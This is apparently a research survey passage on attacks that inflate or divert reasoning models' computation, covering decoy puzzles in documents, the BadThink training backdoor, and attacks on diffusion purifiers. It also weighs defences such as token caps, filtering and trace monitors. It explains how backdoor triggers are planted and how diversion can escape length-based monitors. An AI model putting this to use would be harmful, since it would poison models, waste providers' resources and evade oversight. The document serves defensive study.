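Kumar and colleagues measured only a slight increase when they tried ReasoningBomb on o1 in OverThink's setting, where the puzzle sits in a document beside a separate question. This placement probably weakened the attack. ReasoningBomb's puzzle is normally the user's whole message, so solving it is the task. In the document, it lacks the plausible reason for solving it that OverThink's own decoys supply. Liu and colleagues did not test o1, but GPT-5's modest average suggests that OpenAI's models may also be less susceptible to these puzzles.

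OverThink does equally badly outside the setting it was designed for. In the ReasoningBomb tests, its general-purpose decoy drew only 867 reasoning tokens from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kumar and colleagues reached 12,800 on the same model with a decoy tailored to the text. The general-purpose decoy still beat every version of ReasoningBomb on two of the ten models, MiniMax-M2 and GPT-5. Comparisons between these attacks therefore depend as much on the setting as on the attacks themselves, and a defender has to consider both hostile users and hostile documents.

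### Triggers planted in training

An attacker who can tamper with training data doesn't need to search for a puzzle. BoT, the backdoor described earlier, taught models to skip their reasoning when a trigger appeared. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ReasoningBomb's, used a trigger to prolong reasoning instead. The BadThink team altered between 10% and 40% of a set of questions with worked solutions. They added a trigger to each altered question and a long preamble before the original reasoning, but left the correct answer unchanged. A model trained on the mixture learns to write at length when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

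The trigger is a polite instruction in language so formal that ordinary users are unlikely to type it by accident. An auxiliary language model wrote the preamble through repeated rounds of drafting and scoring for fluency and relevance, with a minimum length of 20,000 or 40,000 words. The preamble deliberately contains no concrete steps towards the solution, so the backdoor trains the model to write padding, unlike a decoy, which gives it something to work out.

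The table gives the results for the longer preamble. Length is the triggered trace's length divided by the normal trace's length, and accuracy is the change in accuracy that the trigger caused.

| Model | Length, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Length, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 17.6× | −37.1% | 62.6× | −81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 14.9× | −8.4% | 63.9× | −5.3% |
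| OpenR1, 7B | 10.7× | −9.1% | 51.3× | −26.7% |
| Light-R1, 7B | 16.4× | −23.1% | 57.4× | −85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 17.1× | 0% | 54.8× | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 12.1× | −7.7% | 59.6× | 0% |

BadThink roughly preserves the final answers of the two largest models but not those of the smaller ones, although the researchers say that it preserves the final answer. Two of the smaller models lost more than 80% of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, so anyone who depended on their answers would soon notice a fault. The researchers suggest that very long traces overwhelm small models. Some tests probably used only about 15 problems, because many of the published changes equal simple fractions such as 1/13, 3/13 and 6/7. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance.

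Liu and colleagues suggest that the multiples are larger on GSM8K because its problems encourage more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation, which also applies to OverThink's decoys, is that the preamble adds a similar number of tokens to every trace, so the multiple is larger on easy problems, where normal traces are shorter.

Altering 10% of the training examples was enough to make every triggered trace at least twice the normal median length. Without the trigger, accuracy mostly stayed within a few per cent of the original model's. The largest drop was 13.3%, for the smallest model on GSM8K with the shorter preamble. As with BoT, tests on ordinary problems might therefore not reveal the tampering.

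The researchers also tried a cruder method, repeating the original reasoning several times in each altered example. With twelve repetitions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 204 times as much as normal on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell by 29%.

BadThink describes itself as the first backdoor designed to cause overthinking. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption lists another from 2025, BadReasoner by Yi and colleagues, and classes both as overthinking that stays on the task, not as unbounded drift. This makes them harder to recognise as malfunctions than a model that repeats one sentence until it reaches its limit.

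### From tests to real incidents

ReasoningBomb cites no case of anyone other than researchers attacking a working service. Its closest example is a demonstration in which two of its puzzles each kept DeepSeek's public chatbot thinking for more than ten minutes. The disruption at DeepSeek-R1's launch, described earlier, involved no attacker.

A long trace on one request also doesn't mean a service will fail. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, argue that the outcome depends on the system around the model: how much spare capacity it has, whether caps or timeouts cut the work short, whether delays accumulate in a queue, whether other users share the hardware, and what the system does when an answer is late.

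Suppose attackers add 1% more requests to a service, and each takes 16 times as much computation as a normal one. The total work rises by 16%. To take two hypothetical loads, a service running at 40% of capacity would rise to about 46%, and few users would notice. One running at 90% would need about 104%, and its queue would grow until the attack stopped or the provider turned requests away.

Providers could also struggle to recognise such an attack in their own records. The prompts look like difficult puzzles, which many customers submit in good faith, and an attacker can spread them across several accounts. A rise in computing costs might then look like ordinary growth in use, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack.

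## Attacks on the steps of image purifiers

Computer-vision researchers faced a similar problem before reasoning models existed. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An image purifier cleans the image in several steps before it reaches the classifier. Like a longer reasoning trace, it uses extra computation on each input to make the model harder to attack. Early tests overestimated how robust purifiers were because their attacks could not properly handle the intermediate steps.

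### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a purifier called DiffPure. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure works in three stages:

1. It adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out any small changes an attacker has made.
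2. The diffusion model removes the noise over many small steps.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The first stage follows this formula:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here xₐ is the attacked image and ε is random noise drawn separately for each pixel. The noise level t\* ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α(t\*) falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises.

Nie and colleagues prove that attacked and clean images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. The proof doesn't show how much noise is safe, and the noise hides the object as well as the attack. If there is too little noise, the attacker's changes remain, but if there is too much, the diffusion model has to fill in most of the picture and may produce a different object.

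*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a schedule that turns an image into noise over 1,000 steps. The weights on the image and the noise are 0.99 and 0.11 after 30 steps, 0.95 and 0.32 after 100, and 0.63 and 0.78 after 300. As the number of steps increased, robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, rose until about 200 steps and then fell. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout.

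Nie and colleagues chose t\* = 0.1, or about 100 steps, for their main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255. At t\* = 0.1, the noise in a typical pixel is about five times as large as the largest change allowed. But an attacker can coordinate changes across many pixels, so noise that hides the change in each pixel may not hide the overall pattern.

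DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% in this test, while the best comparable classifier with adversarial training had 65.24%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, DiffPure reached 40.93% against changes of up to 4/255.

### Why the early attacks were weak

An attacker with full access to a classifier can use gradients to change the image slightly towards a wrong label, then repeat the process. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the gradient calculation has to go back through every denoising step. If L is the attacker's objective and x′ₜ is the partly cleaned image at noise level t, then

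∂L/∂x′ₜ₊₁ = ∂L/∂x′ₜ · ∂x′ₜ/∂x′ₜ₊₁

The gradient for the original image is a long product with one factor for each step. If every step multiplied the gradient's size by 0.95, less than 1% would remain after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.05 would make it grow about 130-fold. Such a gradient can be too small or too unstable to guide the attack.

Memory is another obstacle, because calculating the gradient directly requires storing the intermediate results of every step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB diffusion model takes up to 25 GB. The purifier also draws fresh noise on each run, so the same image gives a different gradient every time. Attackers usually average the gradients from several runs to reduce this variation.

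Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Other researchers used BPDA, a cruder approximation that typically calculates the gradient as though the purifier returned the image unchanged.

If an attack with a poor gradient fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the defence's accuracy against the best possible attack.

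Lee and Kim showed how much the gradient mattered by changing only how they calculated it. They built a "surrogate" purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the whole calculation fits in memory. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. The type of attack also mattered, as AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for ordinary classifiers that Nie and colleagues had used, left DiffPure with 63.60%.

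A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. GDMP is a purifier that can guide each denoising step to keep the result similar to the incoming image. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity.

| Guidance | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
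| Pixel-by-pixel similarity | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, guidance seems to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. The surrogate attack shows a large loss, probably because guidance pulls the image back towards the attacked version.

In Nie and colleagues' own tests, DiffPure's apparent robustness depended heavily on randomness. A version with deterministic denoising was slightly more accurate on clean images, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence. But randomness also makes gradients noisier, so the randomised version may have scored higher partly because the attack on it was weaker.

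### Pushing the intermediate images off course

Most attacks on purifiers measure success only by the classifier's output at the end of the process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added an objective for the intermediate images. Let xₜ be the image at noise level t while the purifier is adding noise, and x′ₜ the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The attack tries to increase

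L = L\_class + λ · average over t of [w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

L\_class measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, d is the distance between the two images, w(t) is a weight for each noise level, and λ sets the balance. Pushing each pair apart makes the diffusion model reconstruct the wrong picture. A wrong picture may still get the right label, so the attack also needs the classifier term.

Gradients from early intermediate images pass back through fewer denoising steps to reach the input. The attack worked best when Kang and colleagues spread the added objective over the whole denoising process instead of concentrating it on the first or last third. They saved memory by storing the intermediate images and recalculating one step at a time.

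Du, Hill and Cai (2026) calculated exact gradients with a similar memory-saving method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, but their objective depended only on the classifier's output. The table compares the robust accuracies that the four teams reported for DiffPure or a close equivalent.

| Dataset and largest change | Nie and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Lee and Kim | Du and colleagues |
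|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% | 46.84% | 42.75% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 38.71% | – |

Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack barely improved on the original test, but they ran it for only 20 iterations, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on the need for DiffAttack's intermediate objective. Kang and colleagues changed both the gradient calculation and the objective. Lee and Kim got nearly the same result by changing only the gradient calculation, and Du and colleagues got a lower result with exact gradients and no intermediate objective. Gradients that shrink along the chain may therefore have been less of a problem than inaccurate ones. Many of these attacks use only the sign of each gradient value, so shrinking all the values equally would not change the attack.

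Du and colleagues also reran DiffAttack and found it weaker than published. It left the purifier with a robust accuracy of 55.49%, or 61.57% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. The difference may come from how researchers count successes. If a random purifier makes an image unrecognisable 5% of the time, that image has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent runs, even if the attack has no effect. Counting the first failure as a success would then attribute the purifier's random errors to the attack.

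However, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly does benefit from that bad luck. The average measures how well an attack works in a single attempt, but the first failure matters more for a system that allows unlimited attempts.

The true robust accuracy may be lower than any of these figures. *ADBM* (2024) argues that Lee and Kim's surrogate does not give the full gradient, and that another attack used full gradients but too few iterations or samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% after researchers controlled for the randomness. Attackers usually can't control a purifier's random draws, so that case is unusually favourable to them.

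Even an exact gradient doesn't guarantee a thorough test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied exact-gradient attacks to purifiers for web pages that an agent reads. Extending the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages cut one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points and a second purifier's by another 2.5.

### What the extra computation bought

Purification still helps. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that an undefended classifier of the same design labelled none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 43% for the purified one under Du and colleagues' attack. Adversarial training does better, with Lee and Kim measuring 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier of this design. Adversarial training also adds no computation when the classifier labels an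 image.

The benefit also depends on how the purifier uses its computation. In Lee and Kim's tests, more denoising steps improved robustness, even when the attack used as many steps as the defence. They could test this only up to 20 steps, the most that fitted in 40 GB of memory. Repeating the process of adding and removing noise also improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

Averaging the results of several separate purifications did not make the classifier more robust. In Du and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of purifications from one to 50 raised accuracy on clean images from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%.

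Adding a purifier can weaken an already robust classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than separately. But under Lee and Kim's attack, one adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% without purification, 58.24% after purification with 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% with 200.

Croce and colleagues found the same problem in other defences that adjust the image or the classifier separately for each input. They re-evaluated nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, and the table covers the eight they tested with changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the underlying classifier's robust accuracy without the defence.

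| What the defence does | Slowdown | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves internal features to a stable point | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters the image to weaken wrong labels | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the image to favour the first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the image until a detector rates it clean | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
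| Restores structure found in natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Uses a detector to correct the image in one step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defences built on a robust classifier improved it, and four made it worse. Of the other three, two gained five percentage points or less. The third, which adds and removes noise, gained 33.7 points but still did worse than adversarial training and took 176 times as long as the undefended classifier.

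The defence with the 518-fold slowdown adjusts an image until the classifier responds similarly to two altered copies of it. Croce and colleagues attacked this process by averaging gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushed each one towards a wrong label, and robust accuracy fell to 3.7%. The original evaluation had used a simple attack made for the undefended classifier, so the drop doesn't show how much using the intermediate images contributed.

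The defence that favours the first guess could hardly have helped. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, which almost never changes the label. Its claimed accuracy of 79.2% arose because the high confidence disrupted attacks that rely on confidence scores. An attack that used only the final label succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

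AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier, which weakened the test behind the claimed 57.76% for the defence that moves internal features to a stable point. In part of that test, the developers ran AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and gave the resulting images to the defended one. The undefended classifier was already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered.

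### Earlier attacks on computation

The owner of an image purifier usually fixes its number of steps, so an attacker can corrupt the result but can't change the amount of computation. Other neural networks adjust their amount of computation to the input. Gu and colleagues classify attacks on such networks, along with prolonging attacks on reasoning models, as "intermediate-work amplification", in which an input creates more work for some internal stage than a normal input would.

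Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Some hardware saves energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, so one kind of sponge example makes fewer of the network's internal values zero. Another makes a language model process or generate more tokens. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2021) reported that such inputs increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200.

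Early-exit networks save time on easy inputs by measuring confidence at several points and stopping once it is high enough. A slowdown attack changes an image to keep confidence too low for an early exit, so the network runs to the end. The attack in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong et al., 2021) eliminated 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits and made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical deployment on small connected devices.

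The depth of an early-exit network limits how much computation an attack can add. If an ordinary image uses a quarter of the layers, an attacked one can take about four times as much computation, plus the extra confidence checks. A reasoning model is limited only by its output cap or context length, so a decoy problem can increase the computation for an easy question by a much larger factor.

### How far the parallel goes

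The input influences the steps meant to protect the answer or save computation in purifiers, early-exit networks and reasoning models. The table shows the main differences, assuming the attacker has the weights of the purifier or early-exit network but uses the reasoning model as an ordinary customer.

| | Diffusion purifier | Early-exit network | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each step works from | The current noisy image | The previous layer's output | The prompt and the whole trace so far |
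| Number of steps | Chosen by the owner | Depends on the input, up to a fixed depth | Depends on the input, up to a cap |
| Gradient through the steps | Exact, with enough computation | Exact, except for the decision to stop | Not available |
| Intermediate states the attacker sees | All except the defender's random draws | All | A summary of the trace or nothing, in many products |

A purifier runs for a fixed number of steps, so it is more like a reasoning model under budget forcing than one that decides for itself when to stop. DiffAttack is closest to a diversion attack, since it sends a fixed-length process towards the wrong result. Shortening and prolonging attacks have no equivalent against a standard purifier, so research on purifiers can't show how well a defence would hold up if the attacker could change its budget. Early-exit networks are the better precedent for attacks of that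 kind.

Reasoning models are harder to test than purifiers, even with access to the weights. A purifier's images consist of continuous values, so a small change to the input produces a small, calculable change at every step. A reasoning model chooses one token at a time, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through those discrete choices. Attackers can still use gradients to find a suffix that makes a particular output more likely, but they can't calculate exactly its effect on the answer across every trace the model might write. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the exact-gradient test that lowered DiffPure's score.

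The robust accuracies first reported for purifiers were too high because the attacks didn't properly account for the purification steps. Most experiments that raised a reasoning model's budget have a similar weakness, because their attacks weren't designed to manipulate the trace. Their success rates may understate what a better attacker could do, but the size of that gap can't be estimated from the drop in DiffPure's score.

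Hiding the intermediate steps probably protects a reasoning model less than it protects an image purifier, because attackers depend less on gradients with reasoning models. Attacks without gradients did poorly against the purifier DiffPure. Kang and colleagues report that under Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's output scores, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 82.81%, not far below its 89.02% on clean images. Reasoning models read ordinary language, and attackers have diverted them with puzzles written by another language model.

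Mistakes can also persist differently in image purifiers and reasoning models. Each denoising step receives only the current image, so later steps may remove an error that an earlier one introduced. In a reasoning trace, a false conclusion stays in the text that the model builds on, although the model can detect and reject it. A purifier cannot recognise that an input is an attack or follow an instruction to ignore part of it.

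This difference may explain why the two fields have different findings about models that are already robust. Purification weakened robust classifiers, whereas McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that extra computation helps robust models most. In another of their experiments, an attacker adjusted an image to make a vision model repeat an insult written in it. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to give the reply the attacker wants. After 100 steps, an instruction to ignore text in the image raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, their most robust model, but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training.

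The instruction told the model what to ignore and left the image intact, while a purifier changes the image and may remove details that a robust classifier uses. Longer reasoning is more like the instruction than like a purifier, so the fact that purifiers fail on robust classifiers is weak evidence that longer reasoning would fail too.

Attacks on purifiers and on reasoning models also differ in how much computation they require from the attacker. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 attack used 200 iterations of 20 purifications each, or 4,000 to attack one image, while the defender could purify it once. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a purifier with only nine steps took two high-end A100 processors two days, at a rate of 16 images per processor per day. Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence's extra computation could become an advantage if it forced attackers to compute even more.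 Adding steps to a purifier increases computation for both sides, but the attacker does thousands of times as much for each image. With a decoy problem for reasoning models, the attacker can search once and reuse the result, while the victim bears the extra computation every time a model reads it.

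## Tests of defences for the thinking budget

The simplest defence against a decoy problem is a cap on how many tokens the model may generate. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap has no bypass rate, because it applies to every request and doesn't have to recognise an attack. However, it also cuts off responses to honest users whose requests need more tokens.

### How a cap can shorten reasoning

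Some models need a token cap even when nobody attacks them. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), small thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes did not stop reasoning on their own, so the evaluation cut them off after 32,000 tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that traps a model in a loop with a crafted embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Every attacked run continued until it reached the cap of 4,000 tokens, and the other mitigations tested failed.

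A cap on reasoning tokens that is meant to limit prolonging attacks can cause the same harm as a shortening attack. OverThink's strongest decoy raised GPT-5's average reasoning from 640 tokens to 15,500. If the model solves the decoy before it turns to the user's question, the decoy alone would take about 14,860 tokens in an average run. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the model would run out a little over halfway through the decoy and have none left for the question.

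The user's reply then depends on what the cap covers. If it covers the trace and the answer together, the reply is empty. If it covers only the trace and the software then makes the model answer, the model does so before it has begun to reason about the question. In the car-seat example, the shopper might get a summary that repeats the false recall, because the model hadn't reasoned about who wrote it.

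A higher cap doesn't remove the problem. Let d be the tokens that the decoy takes, b the tokens that the question needs and C the cap on the trace. The cap saves tokens only if C is less than d + b. If the model solves the decoy first, the question then gets

max(C − d, 0) < b

so every token that the cap saves comes out of the reasoning about the question, until none is left. With GPT-5, a cap of 15,000 would save only 500 tokens, or about 3%, but would leave 140 of the 640 tokens that the question needs. If the model reasoned about the question first, a forced answer could still be sound.

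Caps also cut off legitimately hard requests. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 6,100 tokens per problem under a limit of roughly 8,000. A cap of 2,048 cut off 93.3% of its attempts and reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. *Settle* (2026) measured a smaller decline for Qwen3-4B, from 95.2% accuracy with a cap of about 16,000 tokens to 87.7% with 4,096 and 80.8% with 2,560.

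Even a large cap cuts off some ordinary reasoning traces. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), raising the cap from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of ordinary traces cut off from 44% to 11%. All of these tests used small models on demanding problems, so a cap would probably interrupt fewer everyday requests.

A low cap doesn't fully protect other users either. Even with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the server in Liu and colleagues' simulation handled 28.5% fewer ordinary requests per minute when 10% of requests were malicious.

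Wang and colleagues, who developed the genetic algorithm for missing-premise problems, suggest that providers could also limit how many tokens each user may consume over time. This would slow down a hostile user with one account. It wouldn't stop attacks through a poisoned web page, because the extra tokens would count against the people whose assistants read the page.

### Screening and rewriting outside text

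Removing the decoy before the model reads it would avoid the trade-off that a cap imposes. Kumar and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on MuSR's story problems, using both the general-purpose decoy and the tailored one. Guardrail classifiers flag suspicious inputs, filtering uses GPT-4o to keep only the text relevant to the question, and paraphrasing uses a model to rewrite the text.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Score for keeping to the question |
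|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General-purpose | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Guardrail classifiers | General-purpose | No change | No change | No change |
| Filtering | General-purpose | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General-purpose | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% | 100% |

None of the three guardrails (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged the decoy. Such classifiers check for forbidden content or the usual signs of a jailbreak, and a laborious arithmetic problem has neither.

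The results for filtering are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues write that the filter is effective at removing decoys, but with the general-purpose decoy the model still used 3,030 reasoning tokens and scored zero for keeping to the question, which means its replies were entirely about the decoy. The filter therefore seems to have kept the decoy and deleted the story, perhaps because the planted text presents the decoy as essential to the question.

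The table gives an accuracy of 30% for the tailored decoy after filtering, but the text gives 40%. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the loss as roughly 50%, which fits a fall from 60% to 30%. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the test may have used as few as ten questions, in which case the two figures differ by one question.

A sample that small could also help explain the strangest result in the table, that adding a decoy raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. It also makes it uncertain how much the defences reduce accuracy. Filtering's fall from 60% to 30% would be a difference of three questions, and paraphrasing's fall from 60% to 50% would be a difference of one.

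Paraphrasing worked better than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion implies. They call the defences largely ineffective and write that the tailored decoy still caused a substantial increase in reasoning after paraphrasing. But that increase was from 540 tokens to 820, and when the general-purpose decoy was paraphrased, the model used fewer tokens than it had without an attack. Their table has no result for the tailored decoy without a defence, so it doesn't show how much either defence reduced its effect.

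It also has no results for filtering or paraphrasing clean text, and honest users would need those to judge the cost. Paraphrasing can be expensive. The Wikipedia articles in OverThink's FreshQA test average about 7,300 tokens, and a paraphrase of similar length would take about as many output tokens as the general-purpose decoy added to o1's reasoning. A developer could reduce this cost by using a cheaper model or paraphrasing each page once and storing the result.

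These defences apply only to text from third parties. When the attacker is the user, the puzzle may be the whole request, so there is nothing irrelevant to remove. The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested rarely flagged ReasoningBomb's prompts. They caught 0.2% by checking the input, 1.3% by checking the first 2,000 tokens of output, and 1.6% by combining both checks. The output check also flagged 1.1% of responses to genuine competition maths problems, so it barely distinguished attacks from legitimate hard problems.

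### What trace length can reveal

A provider can easily record the length of every trace. In a hypothetical example, 98% of a shopping assistant's ordinary traces have between 150 and 2,000 tokens, and a monitor flags everything outside that range. The monitor needs the upper limit to catch a decoy that produces a 20,000-token trace, and the lower limit to catch a shortening attack such as "Think Less" that leaves only ten tokens. It would also flag 2% of honest requests.

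Diversion can escape both limits. If L is the length of the trace and A is any set of lengths that the monitor flags, an attack that changes what the model reasons about but leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged gives

P(L in A | attack) = P(L in A | no attack)

The monitor then flags attacked requests at the same rate as unattacked ones, whatever its limits. Real diversion attacks often lengthen the trace, which makes them somewhat easier to detect, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need the extra length.

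Past records can also mislead a provider choosing the limits, because its own token cap may explain part of the link between long reasoning and wrong answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that longer traces were less often correct, but the token cap had cut off many of the longest ones, and the relationship was much weaker among traces that had ended by themselves.

A provider could also try to detect an attack before the trace begins. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a predictor that estimates a trace's length from the model's internal state. The researchers took 100 ordinary questions, made an OverThink version of each, and checked whether the predicted length was much greater for the attacked version. They report that the predictor shows potential for detecting such attacks.

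This comparison suits applications that keep the user's question separate from the retrieved text, because the developer can supply both versions. But the test compared only ordinary questions with attacked ones, so it can't show how often the check would flag a difficult document attached by an honest user.

### Monitoring what the trace is about

A monitor has to read the reasoning trace to detect diversion, so for most commercial models the provider would have to run it. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) describes a monitor that works while the model is still reasoning.

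The monitor is a second language model. Each time the target model finishes a paragraph, the monitor receives that paragraph along with the original problem and the trace so far. It checks the paragraph against a list of nine errors, then returns a verdict, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation and an explanation. If it finds an error, it stops the target model.

Three of the nine errors correspond roughly to the three attacks. A shortening attack produces a premature conclusion, "goal deviation" covers reasoning that drifts away from the problem, and a reasoning loop is one form of prolonging. But when human annotators labelled errors in 200 traces from OverThink attacks, they classed 74.5% as misinterpretations of the problem and 25% as goal deviation. A monitor that looked only for loops would therefore miss most decoys.

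Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 87.11%, using Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor. Accuracy here is the share of 450 faulty traces in which the monitor correctly identified the first faulty step. It differs from a detection rate because an alarm one step late counts as a failure, even if it would have stopped the attack. The scores were 94% for loops, 98% for goal deviation and 92% for premature conclusions, but only 42% when the model had overlooked a condition in the problem. Gemini's score for loops fell to 2% without the list of errors in its instructions.

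The monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 correct traces (1.04%). The rate is probably higher for long traces, because the monitor makes a separate decision about each paragraph, so the users who most need long reasoning would lose it most often. If these decisions are independent and the 193 traces averaged ten paragraphs, an invented figure, the false alarm rate is about 0.1% per paragraph. An honest request that needs 300 paragraphs of reasoning would then have about a 27% chance of a false alarm.

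Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor in their tests on live attacks. The table shows how many reasoning tokens two small models used on attacked questions, as a multiple of their normal use.

| Target model | Attack | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | OverThink | 3.39× | 0.67× |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Deadlock | 33.86× | 0.11× |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | OverThink | 29.74× | 0.26× |
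| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85× | 4.69× |

The monitor also worked well against two attacks meant to cause wrong answers. It cut the success rate of BadChain, which puts corrupted examples in the prompt, from 78% to zero against DeepSeek-V3.2. The other attack plants a wrong answer before the model starts reasoning, and its success rate fell from 30% to 3%.

These figures count a stopped response as a success for the defence. A ratio of 0.11 means the monitor usually stopped the model long before it would normally have finished, so the user probably got no answer. OverThink is designed to leave the answer intact, so the monitor saves the developer money but denies the user an answer they would otherwise have received. To give the user an answer, the application would have to remove the suspicious text and run the request again.

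The choice of monitor also matters. GPT-4o identified the first faulty step in only 68.67% of traces, and the published false-alarm rate is for Gemini, not GPT-4o. The low ratios could therefore mean either that GPT-4o recognised the attacks or that it stopped the target models too readily.

Running the monitor also takes computation on every honest request. If a trace has n paragraphs of m tokens each and the monitor rereads everything so far after each one, it reads

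m · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of reasoning in total. For a trace of 4,000 tokens in 40 paragraphs, that is 82,000 tokens. Caching the repeated text would make this cheaper, but the cost still rises faster than the length of the trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation could limit large-scale use. The delay for the user is smaller, because the monitor runs alongside the target model.

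In one failed case, Phi-4-mini-reasoning entered a loop without paragraph breaks, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step and detected the problem only after the model had finished. The total time rose from 42 seconds to 50. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the trace after a fixed number of tokens instead.

Other monitors read a model's internal state rather than its words. *ROM* (2026) trains a detector to recognise when a model has reached a correct solution and is only repeating or rechecking it. Its training labels mark everything up to the end of the first correct solution as efficient. Work on a decoy that comes before the answer would therefore count as efficient, even though a defender wants to stop it.

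*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses attention patterns to distinguish excessive reflection from persistent looping, then adjusts the attention towards the patterns observed in normal reasoning. Because this corrects the model instead of stopping it, the user could still get an answer. The method requires access to the model while it runs, so only a provider or someone hosting an open model could use it.

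### Setting effort from the trusted question

Kumar and colleagues propose, but did not test, choosing the requested effort from the user's question alone, before the model or a router sees any outside text. A poisoned page could then no longer make the system select a weaker setting or one that uses more compute.

Their results suggest that this would limit the damage but not prevent it, because even at low effort a decoy made o1 use six times as many tokens as it used at high effort without one. A developer would still need a cap, which would have the side effects described above.

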